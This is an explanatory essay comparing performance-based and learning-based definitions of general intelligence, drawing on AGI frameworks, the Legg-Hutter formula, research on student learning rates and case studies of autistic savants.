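# Learning ability and superhuman performance as evidence of general intelligence

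## Two ideas of intelligence, and what makes a result evidence

General intelligence is the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks, including ones the person or machine was not prepared for. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century. Computer scientists use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a machine that has it at about human level, though they disagree on the exact definition.

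Much of the disagreement concerns the relation between skill and learning. Skill is the level of performance a system reaches on a given task, and the performance view equates intelligence with skill. The learning view equates it with learning ability, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks from a given amount of experience. A machine can be highly skilled at one task without being able to learn others. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could play the world champion Garry Kasparov on level terms, but Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

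### The performance view

The best-known performance definition belongs to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its Charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine meets this definition by doing the work. It makes no difference how the machine came by its skills, or whether it could pick up a new trade next year. (The company itself now leans on the term less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new set of principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, with more about present concerns and less about a future AGI.)

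In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a more detailed scheme called "Levels of AGI", a grid with depth of performance on one axis and breadth on the other. The performance percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
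|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

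The placements of general systems are three years old and are a poor guide to current ones, but the structure has lasted better. It separates superhuman performance, meaning performance above that of the best humans, from generality. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, has the highest level of performance but is classed as narrow. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, regardless of its best results. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

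Their first principle is that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. Yet the general column includes "learning new skills" among its tasks, and they call this ability essential because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. The leading performance scheme therefore already includes learning as one of the things a system must perform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, still uses human ability as the standard and proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

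### The learning view

The learning view is old in psychology. Legg and Hutter quote H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes, including errors in reasoning, that an adult would know to avoid.

Standard IQ tests do not settle the matter, because they are static and record only what a person knows and can solve at the time of the test. Someone who has a great capacity to learn but very little schooling could score badly. A dynamic test would set a series of problems, give feedback after each attempt and record how the person improves. Psychologists use dynamic tests less often, partly because they take more of the tester's time and make it easier for the tester to bias the result.

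François Chollet, an AI researcher, brought the learning view into the AGI debate in 2019. He defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. (His formula, and the ARC-AGI benchmark that he built on the idea, need a fuller treatment of their own.)

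In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the term AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which means a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The group includes Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They make a good practical argument that defining AGI by performance requires testing an ever-growing list of tasks, while defining it by learning at least provides a single quantity to measure.

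They also deny that people are general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, since ordinary computer programs play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the ordinary idea of general intelligence, which requires handling a wide range of tasks rather than all of them.

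A weakness in their own proposal matters more here. Speed of adaptation could be measured in hours, examples or computing power, and these measures may rank systems differently. Worse, a system that has already trained on a thousand similar tasks will adapt quickly to the next one, and measuring only from the start of the new task counts the benefit of that training as speed of adaptation. Unlike Chollet's definition, theirs makes no allowance for earlier training.

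The choice of view can change the verdict on a given machine. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He assessed the claim under several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It passed under a performance definition but failed under a skill-acquisition definition and under graded scales of the "Levels of AGI" kind, which require breadth as well as high scores. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure anything about the machines.

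### Turing's paper contains both

Both views appear in the paper that founded the debate, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The game is a test of performance because the interrogator can judge only by the answers.

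In the last part of the paper, Turing considered how to build such a machine. He estimated that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so some sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to discard any work. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one and "see how well it learns", then try another and keep the better one. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

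Turing proposed education as a way to build a machine that could play the imitation game, and never claimed that intelligence consists in learning. But early in their education, child machines cannot hold a conversation, so an experimenter comparing two of them can only rank them by how they learn. The paper therefore contains a learning test as well as the famous performance test, and the two could give different results. For example, a machine that sixty programmers wrote line by line might play the game as well as a machine educated by a teacher, but one would expect the educated machine to do better on a subject that neither the programmers nor the teacher had thought of.

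### A formula that scores total reward

Legg and Hutter tried to capture both ideas in one number. They drew on ten psychologists' definitions to define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically using a framework from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. An agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count will discover this and change its guess.

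Their measure of an agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
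- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The large sigma adds up the results over all of them.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, from the first move onwards.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

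The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial can fit the same numbers and give 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to define intelligence. The objection matters because different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents.

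$V$, the total reward, is the important term for the dispute between performance and learning, because any reward an agent misses while it is still learning lowers its score. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with two agents, before they cap the total at 1. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at round 1,000.

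With the cap in place, early mistakes can lower an agent's score much more. Another of their environments rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, and each possible reward is half the size of the one before. The best strategy is to alternate between actions. An agent that misses the first two rewards while it works this out has lost three quarters of the total available reward.

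So a fast learner scores higher than a slow one, and an agent that happened to alternate from the start scores higher than either. The formula has no separate term for learning and deducts nothing for knowledge the agent started with. Learning matters because the set of environments is endless and no designer could supply the answer to each. Deep Blue does superbly in one environment, a fairly complex one with a small weight, and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten this learner repeats the action that has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random.

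Nobody can compute an agent's score, because no procedure finds $K$ for every environment. But the measure is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as a rise in a "hypothetical" Legg-Hutter score.

### Block's machine, and where a performance comes from

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that is a problem for every test of behaviour, including this one. As Legg and Hutter report the argument, the machine passes Turing's test using only an enormous look-up table of questions and answers. It finds the entry that matches what the interrogator typed and prints the reply beside it. Nobody could build it, because even if people used only 1,000 different words, there would be $10^{300}$ possible strings of 100 words, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the machine is finite and logically possible, and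 few people would call it intelligent.

Legg and Hutter answer that it doesn't matter whether the machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurd table, because a machine with a very high score works well in a huge range of environments by definition. That is a fair answer for an engineer who already knows the score, but nobody ever does. A tester sees a sample of tasks and has to infer how the machine will do on the rest, so it matters a great deal how the machine produced its answers. A system that worked them out will probably manage the next question, but a table will manage it only if somebody put the answer in. Real systems can partly resemble Block's machine. For example, a language model whose training text included a test's questions and answers may repeat them without being able to solve a similar problem.

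To judge a performance, we need to know how it came about, which three terms help to describe. Priors are what a learner brings to a task before its first example, whether from evolution, design or earlier learning. Transfer is using what was learnt in one task or medium in another, as when a cyclist finds it easier to learn to ride a motorcycle. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It is easy to misread without knowing the learner's priors, because a learner that starts with most of the answer needs very few examples.

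Psychologists draw a related distinction between fluid ability, the flexible capacity to deal with new problems, and crystallised ability, the knowledge and skill a person has built up over time. The distinction goes back to Raymond Cattell. A teenager may match an adult in fluid ability but have less crystallised ability because they have had less time to learn. Neither term means quite the same as learning ability, because a person can solve a new puzzle without retaining anything from it.

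Ordinary learning means acquiring a skill by a general method, such as reading, practice with feedback, or the standard training of a neural network, that can be used for many tasks. The alternative is a solution that someone builds by hand for one task. If a system acquired its skill by ordinary learning, there is some reason to think the same method would work on other tasks, whereas a hand-built solution gives no such reason, however good it is.

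### Three grades of generality

People call very different things "general", and an argument can go wrong by sliding between them.

The least general programs are those built for a single task. The standard example is Deep Blue, whose strength at chess is evidence of its engineers' intelligence but gives no reason to expect it to do well at anything else.

Engineers train some general methods afresh for each task. The crude table-keeping learner, for example, can start with an empty table in any environment and improve, but a table filled in one game is no help in another. AlphaZero likewise used a single method to produce strong play at chess, shogi and Go, with separate training for each. Each trained system is a specialist even though the method is general, and people decide what to train it on and when to start again.

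A single trained system that does many tasks is a stronger candidate for general intelligence. The usual example is a language model, which learns to predict text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers inside the network that hold what it has learnt. The model then uses the same weights to translate, do arithmetic and summarise legal texts. It may also do new tasks by in-context learning, which means using material in its current input, such as instructions or worked examples, without changing its weights. Whether a system that retains nothing afterwards can count as intelligent is a separate dispute. Doing many tasks does not by itself show that a system can handle unfamiliar ones, since its training may have covered every task it was tested on, and a tester has to check for that.

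### When a result is evidence

A result is evidence for general intelligence if a general system is more likely to produce it than a system that is not general. Statisticians measure the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result given a general system divided by its probability given a system that is not general. A ratio above 1 supports generality, and a higher ratio supports it more strongly. A ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against generality.

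Suppose a machine takes two tests, one with familiar tasks and one with tasks unlike any in its training. The probabilities here are invented. A general system would score high on either test with probability 0.9. A system that is not general would score high with probability 0.6 on the familiar tasks, because practice on similar tasks is often enough, and 0.1 on the new ones. The last two columns give the probability that the machine is general, for an observer who initially put that probability at 50 per cent.

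| Test (invented figures) | High score if general | High score if not | Likelihood ratio | After a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| New tasks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 10% |

Even if the machine scores the same on both tests, the result on new tasks is much stronger evidence than the result on familiar ones. A sceptic who was 20 per cent confident that the machine had general intelligence would rise to about 27 per cent after seeing the score on familiar tasks, or to about 69 per cent after seeing it on new ones.

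Most arguments about real systems are about the probability in the "if not" column, which depends on what the observer knows about the system's preparation. If the supposedly new tasks turn out to have been in the training data, the 0.1 has to rise, perhaps to 0.6, and the ratio drops from 9 to 1.5 even though the score has not changed. Block's machine is relevant in practice because its table would pass any test whose questions were in it, so an observer could not use those questions to distinguish the table from a mind.

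Ten tests of familiar tasks may together provide little more evidence than two or three, because they are not independent. A system that practised for one of them probably practised for the others. If the results were independent, ten with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to a ratio of about 58.

Superhuman performance at a single task can be weak evidence by this standard. Nearly every adult has general intelligence, but almost none could beat the world chess champion. We wouldn't expect a machine with human-level general intelligence to do so either, while a specialist chess program does it easily. Taken alone, a superhuman result in one field may therefore have a ratio near or below 1. The ratio is higher if the system got there by ordinary learning, from little data and with few priors suited to the task, because a specialist is much less likely to succeed that way.

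## Do people who score higher on intelligence tests learn faster?

If intelligence is learning ability, people who score high on intelligence tests should learn faster than people who score low. Psychologists have tried to check this for about a century, and much of the difficulty has been in measuring learning speed.

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a symposium in which psychologists explained how they would define and measure intelligence. S. S. Colvin of Brown University thought it most helpful to regard intelligence as "equivalent to the capacity to learn", and Herbert Woodrow defined it in much the same way. Colvin thought that the rival definition, adaptability to new problems, put too much weight on problems. Under his own definition, animals that learn only by trial and error also have some intelligence.

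Colvin defended the static tests of the time, such as those of vocabulary and arithmetic, as an indirect measure of learning. He argued that if two children have had the same schooling and one knows more words, that child has probably learnt faster. He acknowledged that all mental testing assumes people have had the same opportunity to learn.

E. L. Thorndike of Columbia University told the symposium that he defined intelligence by performance, as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". He judged a test by how well it predicted other intellectual work. He thought a 12-year-old's score predicted "book-learning" rather accurately for some years, and thinking about machines or crops less accurately. But accurate prediction doesn't show that high scorers learn faster, because a child who is ahead at 12 and still ahead at 15 may have learnt at the same speed as everyone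 else between those ages.

### Gains from practice

Woodrow later doubted the definition. His 1946 review, *The Ability to Learn*, covered experiments in which people took a test, practised the task and took the test again. The experimenters subtracted the first score from the second and correlated the gains with intelligence scores and with gains on other tasks. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) Both sets of correlations were weak. People who improved a lot at one task did not reliably improve a lot at another, and Woodrow concluded that intelligence was not the same thing as the ability to learn.

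Critics later objected that gain scores are unreliable. Every test score includes some luck, and subtracting one score from another removes much of the real difference between people while the luck in both scores remains. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores on each test have a variance of 100, of which 10 is luck. Each test is then 90 per cent reliable, which is very good. Suppose also that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, because people who start well usually finish well. The variance of the gains is

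$$100 + 100 - 2 \times 80 = 40$$

Luck in the two tests adds 20 to the variance in gains, which is half the total. If true gains on two such tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the experimenter would measure only 0.25. Gains are also biased, because anyone who is lucky on the first test will seem to learn less than they did.

This weakens Woodrow's evidence but doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because the results would look much the same whether noise hid a strong relation or the relation was weak. Measured gains are also unreliable when people's true gains are similar, because there is little real variation to detect.

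### Twenty-seven sets of classroom data

Teaching software offers a better measure because it records every attempt. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students in 27 datasets, covering mathematics, science and language courses from late primary school to college. The researchers had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast.

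They divided each course into small skills. In working out 2 × 8 − 30, for example, multiplication and subtraction can count as separate skills. They then fitted this model:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta + \theta_i + \beta_k) + (\delta + \delta_i + \gamma_k)\,T$$

- $p$ is the probability that student $i$ answers a question on skill $k$ correctly at the first try. The left-hand side converts it to log odds, a scale on which 50 per cent is 0 and 80 per cent is about 1.39.
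- $T$ is the number of earlier opportunities the student has had to practise that skill.
- $\theta$ is the typical starting level, $\theta_i$ is the student's difference from it, and $\beta_k$ is the skill's.
- $\delta$ is the typical learning rate, and $\delta_i$ and $\gamma_k$ are the differences due to the student and the skill.

The model fits a straight line for each student. The line's starting height represents the student's initial knowledge, and its slope represents their learning rate. After lectures or reading, the typical student began practice at about 65 per cent correct and needed about seven practice opportunities to reach 80 per cent. The students differed greatly in where they started and much less in how fast they improved.

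| Students ranked by | Measure | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | Correct at the start | 55% | 75% |
| Starting knowledge | Opportunities needed to reach 80% | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Learning rate | Improvement from one opportunity | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Learning rate | Opportunities needed to reach 80% | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Koedinger and colleagues checked that the model could detect differences in learning rate. It recovered large differences that they had added to simulated data. In the real data, learning rates also varied about seven times as much between skills as between students.

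They attribute the differences in starting level mainly to earlier opportunities, such as a parent who talked about fractions while making pancakes. They write that "anyone can learn anything they want", given good conditions and enough effort. This conclusion goes far beyond the data. They apply it to advanced calculus, but many of the datasets come from lessons on fractions and geometry, and the students had already met the entry requirements for their courses.

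The teaching was also unusually good. The software corrected errors immediately, gave hints on demand and showed the right answer when a student needed it, and its designers had already worked out which small skills to practise. The result may confirm the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's claim that most students learn at similar rates under favourable conditions. A student alone with a textbook has to find the important steps and notice their own mistakes, and people probably differ more in how well they do this. Even with the software, learning rates varied more in the language courses. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that students can often reason their way round a gap in their knowledge of mathematics, whereas vocabulary depends on rote memory.

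In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) applied the model to more than 15,000 students using MATHia, Carnegie Learning's mathematics tutor. They also found small differences in learning rate, though they warn that the model is new and estimated some quantities poorly. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of more than 612,000 interactions with college chemistry software, found that students' mathematical preparation strongly affected where they started but had almost no effect on how fast they learnt.

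### Objections to the regularity

Whether the difference in learning rates is small depends on the comparison. The middle half of students spanned 0.018 log odds per opportunity, about a fifth of the typical rate of 0.09. The mathematics teacher Justin Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that, in percentage points, the faster student in the table improves about 1.5 times as fast as the slower one. The table also shows the two students reaching 80 per cent only one opportunity apart. These two comparisons don't match exactly, probably because each entry is a separate median across the datasets.

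Skycak's more important objection is that the model counts anything students learned from a lecture or reading before the practice questions as starting knowledge. He imagines one student who answers 75 per cent of questions correctly after the explanation and reaches 80 per cent after three or four practice questions, and another who starts practice at 55 per cent and needs 13 questions to reach 80. Most teachers would call the first a faster learner. In log odds, however, the first improves by about 0.08 per question and the second by about 0.09. These rates are nearly equal because Skycak took his figures from a calculation that assumed both students learned at the typical rate. Still, he is right that the model cannot distinguish a student who already knew the material from one who understood the explanation at once.

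His own evidence of fast learners is anecdotal. A boy he tutored got the top mark in an advanced calculus exam after doing about 400 problems, while students in a class he taught did about 4,000 each and averaged 3.6 out of 5. But he had already been talking about mathematics with the boy for three years, so this comparison does not isolate learning speed either.

Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found a problem with the estimate of how much learning rates differ. They refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets and at first got nearly the same results as Koedinger and colleagues. They then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which they could usefully do in 20 datasets. Estimated differences in starting knowledge hardly changed, but differences in learning rate grew in 18 of the 20, with a median increase of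 118 per cent.

One possible reason is that learning curves flatten. Imagine that a fast learner gains 1.5 log odds over ten attempts, a slow learner gains 0.5, and neither improves after that. Over the first ten attempts, their average gains are 0.15 and 0.05 per attempt, a gap of 0.10. Over a hundred attempts, the averages are 0.015 and 0.005, a gap of only 0.01. A straight line fitted to a long record therefore makes the two learners look almost alike. Long records also strongly influence the result. In one college dataset, 16 per cent of practice sequences supplied 80 per cent of observations. Many tutors also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so the length of practice isn't random.

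Lee and colleagues also fitted short and long sequences separately in the nine datasets that allowed it, and the estimated differences in learning rate were larger for short sequences in all nine. In a high-school geometry course, sequences of ten attempts or fewer suggest that a student one standard deviation above the average learnt about three times as fast as one the same distance below it. Longer sequences from the same course give a ratio of only about 1.4. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the larger figure is the true one. The replication by Simpson and colleagues doesn't resolve which is right, because it used the same straight-line model.

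### Learning complex material

None of these models includes an intelligence score, so they show how much learning rates vary but not whether faster learners would do better on an intelligence test. To find that out, an experimenter has to measure learning rate and intelligence in the same people.

Some laboratory studies have found a clear link between intelligence test scores and learning when the material was new and complicated. In *Learning of Three-Term Contingencies Correlates with Raven Scores* (2006), Williams and Pearlberg asked people to learn what happened when they pressed each of several keys, where the outcome also depended on which word was on the screen. People who learnt these combinations better tended to score higher on Raven's matrices, a test of working out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Holding several relations in mind may help with both tasks. That could also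 explain part of the contrast with Woodrow's results, since practising a simple task requires less reasoning.

People who score higher on intelligence tests probably learn some things faster, especially complicated things that nobody has broken into steps for them. The evidence does not support the stronger prediction that they learn everything faster.

### The g factor

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean the *g* factor, which Charles Spearman introduced in the early twentieth century. He noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. The *g* factor is a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of this shared variation in test scores, and a person's *g* score estimates their standing on it relative to other people.

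It depends on the group and on the tests. If a school admitted only pupils with nearly equal *g* scores, the factor would explain much less of the variation among them, although no pupil had become less able. Nor does the factor show how evenly one person's abilities are spread. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, compares two test-takers:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
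|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

They have the same average, and might have similar *g* scores, but B fails one task completely. Savants are even more uneven, with an exceptional skill in one area and ordinary or poor ability elsewhere.

Hernández-Orallo proposes a measure of generality for an individual, based on how success falls as tasks get harder:

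$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2m - \psi^2}}$$

Here $\psi$ is capability, the area under a graph of success against difficulty, and $m$ is the same area with each point multiplied by its difficulty. Suppose one person solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond it, while another solves half of the tasks at every level up to 20. Both have a capability of 10. The first has $m = 50$, which makes the square root zero and generality infinite. The second has $m = 100$ and a generality of 0.1. Generality is highest for someone who can do all the easy tasks before any of the hard ones. It can be calculated without comparing the person to others, but it requires a scale of difficulty, and a different scale would give different numbers.

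### Learning rate as the human standard

A weak correlation between intelligence scores and learning rates would not refute the learning view. Correlations describe how people differ, and general intelligence may depend mostly on what they share. Among healthy adults, the number of legs does not correlate with walking speed because nearly everyone has two, but legs still matter for walking. Similarly, even Koedinger's slower students could all learn languages, school subjects and games.

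Human learning is harder to turn into a number that a machine could match. The rate depends on the skill, the teaching and the stretch of practice measured. This is a problem for any definition that includes a learning rate, and critics say Chollet's assumes that the rate is constant. The figure of "seven opportunities" describes students who improved from 65 to 80 per cent correct after a lecture, with immediate feedback and years of schooling behind them. A fair comparison with that figure would have to give the machine similar preparation and teaching, start it at the same level and count the same stretch of practice.

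## Savants: exceptional skill without general ability

People with savant syndrome have a developmental condition, most often autism, and an exceptional skill in one or a few fields. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, describe savant skills as far above the person's overall level of functioning, so the same skill might be unremarkable in someone else. Prodigious savants also outperform the general population. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, who is autistic, draws highly detailed cityscapes from memory.

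Most savants excel at music, art, arithmetic, remembering facts or calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for a given date). *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant children with autism* estimates that about half of savants are autistic, and puts the share of autistic people with exceptional abilities at 10 to 30 per cent. Hughes and colleagues cite a share as high as 37 per cent. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, note that estimates vary with the criteria used to define a talent, which probably explains much of the spread.

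No particular IQ range defines a savant. Some savants need constant care, but the savants in one experiment by Hughes and colleagues averaged 19 out of 20 on a test of two-digit addition. Bölte and Poustka had earlier found no difference in standard intelligence between savants and other autistic people. One person's scores can also vary enormously from test to test.

### Christopher and the invented language

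Smith and Tsimpli's *Linguistic modularity* (1991) describes Christopher, a young man who lived in an institution because he could not look after himself, but who knew about sixteen languages. He could translate an unfamiliar passage from any of them into English aloud as he read, fluently but with some mistakes.

His non-verbal scores included 75 on Raven's matrices, 40 on a test that asks people to draw a man, and 42, 67 and 52 on three attempts at the non-verbal part of a standard intelligence test, where 100 is average. On the verbal part he scored 89, 102 and 98. In a vocabulary test he scored 121 in English, 114 in German and 110 in French. *The Signs of a Savant*, by Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, adds that he was within normal limits at recognising words but did too badly at recognising faces to get a score. Smith and Tsimpli concluded that giving anyone a single IQ "is silly".

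Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla taught him two new languages to see how he learnt (*Learning the impossible*, 1993). One was Berber, spoken in Morocco and nearby countries. Within minutes he could change a verb from its feminine to its masculine form, though he had seen only two relevant examples. Most beginners ignore such details. He was much less responsive to word order. Nearly all the Berber sentences he had seen put the verb first, but only one of his first twenty translations did. The others were not mistakes, because Berber also allows the English order, but Smith and colleagues suggest that he may have had only one grammar for all his languages.

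The other language was Epun, which the researchers had invented. It began with ordinary grammar, and by the second exercise Christopher made few errors. They then added rules that, as far as they knew, no human language has. Four first-year linguistics students learnt Epun for comparison.

| Rule in Epun | Christopher | The four students |
|---|---|---|
| To make a sentence negative, put the verb before the subject | More than half wrong at first; half right in the next exercise | No mistakes |
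| In the past tense, put the object first | Wrong in all 13 sentences he translated into Epun | Only one made many mistakes |
| After "she and I", use the verb ending for a feminine "they"; after "he and I", use the ending for "you" | Right for "she and I"; used the masculine "they" for "he and I" | One right; the others used the ending for "we" |
| For emphasis, add *-nog* to the third word of the sentence | Failed | All failed |

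The researchers had stated the first two rules in plain English at the top of an exercise, but Christopher still could not apply the past-tense rule. He followed the strange verb endings more closely than most of the students did, however, and his wrong answer for "he and I" was a sensible extension of what he had seen.

Smith and colleagues argue that Christopher has an intact or enhanced faculty for language alongside impaired general reasoning. On this account, nobody's language faculty can handle an unnatural rule, so a learner has to work it out by general reasoning, which the students could do and Christopher could not. The *-nog* rule fits this account less well, because the students failed too, even though counting to three is easy. The students had tried one grammatical hypothesis after another, and Smith and colleagues suspect that people who knew less linguistics might have done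 better.

A simpler explanation for Christopher's trouble with the past tense is that he was very good at words and endings but tended to keep to English word order, whether the language was invented or real. A comparison of one man with four students is too small to show which explanation is right. In a review of Smith and Tsimpli's book about him, the psychologist Elizabeth Bates (1997) doubted both that he was a true savant and that his case proved that language is independent of the rest of the mind.

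His talent did extend to sign language. Morgan, Smith and colleagues taught him British Sign Language, which depends on hand movements and the use of space (*The effects of modality on BSL development in an exceptional learner*, 2002). He had poor coordination and spatial ability, yet he approached it in largely the same way as he had spoken languages.

### A calendar calculator

*Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes FC, an autistic man who had been interested in calendars and dates since he was six. His parents did not know he could calculate weekdays until researchers tested him in 2011. He named the right day for nine of ten dates between 1993 and 2011, and nine of ten between 2013 and 2031. Guessing would get about three of the twenty right. FC said he thought of the days as musical notes, with C for Monday, D for Tuesday and so on up to B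 for Sunday.

Memory and rules are hard to separate in calendar calculation, though people often dismiss the skill as mere memory. The calendar is very regular. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a given date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two if a 29 February comes in between. There are only 14 yearly calendars, because a year can start on any of seven days and may or may not be a leap year. They recur in a 28-year cycle until a century year such as 2100 interrupts it. Someone who had memorised the 14 calendars and the cycle could therefore answer questions about years they had never looked up.

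*In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* gives a better reason to think that savants grasp the calendar's structure. Calendar calculators see a limited number of calendars and infer the regularities without being taught. They can also work backwards, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can name the day for a single date. Hughes and colleagues also mention that savants name the day for 1 November faster if they have just answered for 1 March, which falls on the same weekday. This is weaker evidence, since repeating an answer may be quicker anyway.

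Savants therefore do generalise within a field, often impressively. FC had probably never faced most of his twenty questions, and Christopher had never seen Berber, but an observer could not have inferred much from either success about how they would cope in another field. So a test of general intelligence needs new kinds of task as well as new examples of familiar ones.

### Where the skills come from

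The most ordinary explanation for savant skill is practice. People without autism can learn to recite thousands of digits of pi with enough training, and savants also seem to need practice. Psychologists disagree about why savants practice so much. Happé and Vital proposed that people who take less interest in others have more time and attention for a hobby. Simner and colleagues proposed that savants have an obsessive urge to rehearse.

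Hughes and colleagues compared these ideas by giving questionnaires to 44 autistic savants, 36 autistic people without a savant skill and 31 people with neither. The savants reported worrying more about getting things "just right" than the other autistic group, which fits the idea of obsessive rehearsal. They did not report worse social skills, which counts against Happé and Vital's idea. But the savants had identified themselves as savants, and a questionnaire cannot show whether the obsession came before the skill.

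If practice is the whole explanation, savants acquire their skills by ordinary learning but practice an unusual amount. Calendar calculation fits this explanation fairly well. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* names two distinguished, unimpaired mathematicians who had the skill, A. C. Aitken and Professor Conway, and suggests that it is rare mainly because few people are interested in it.

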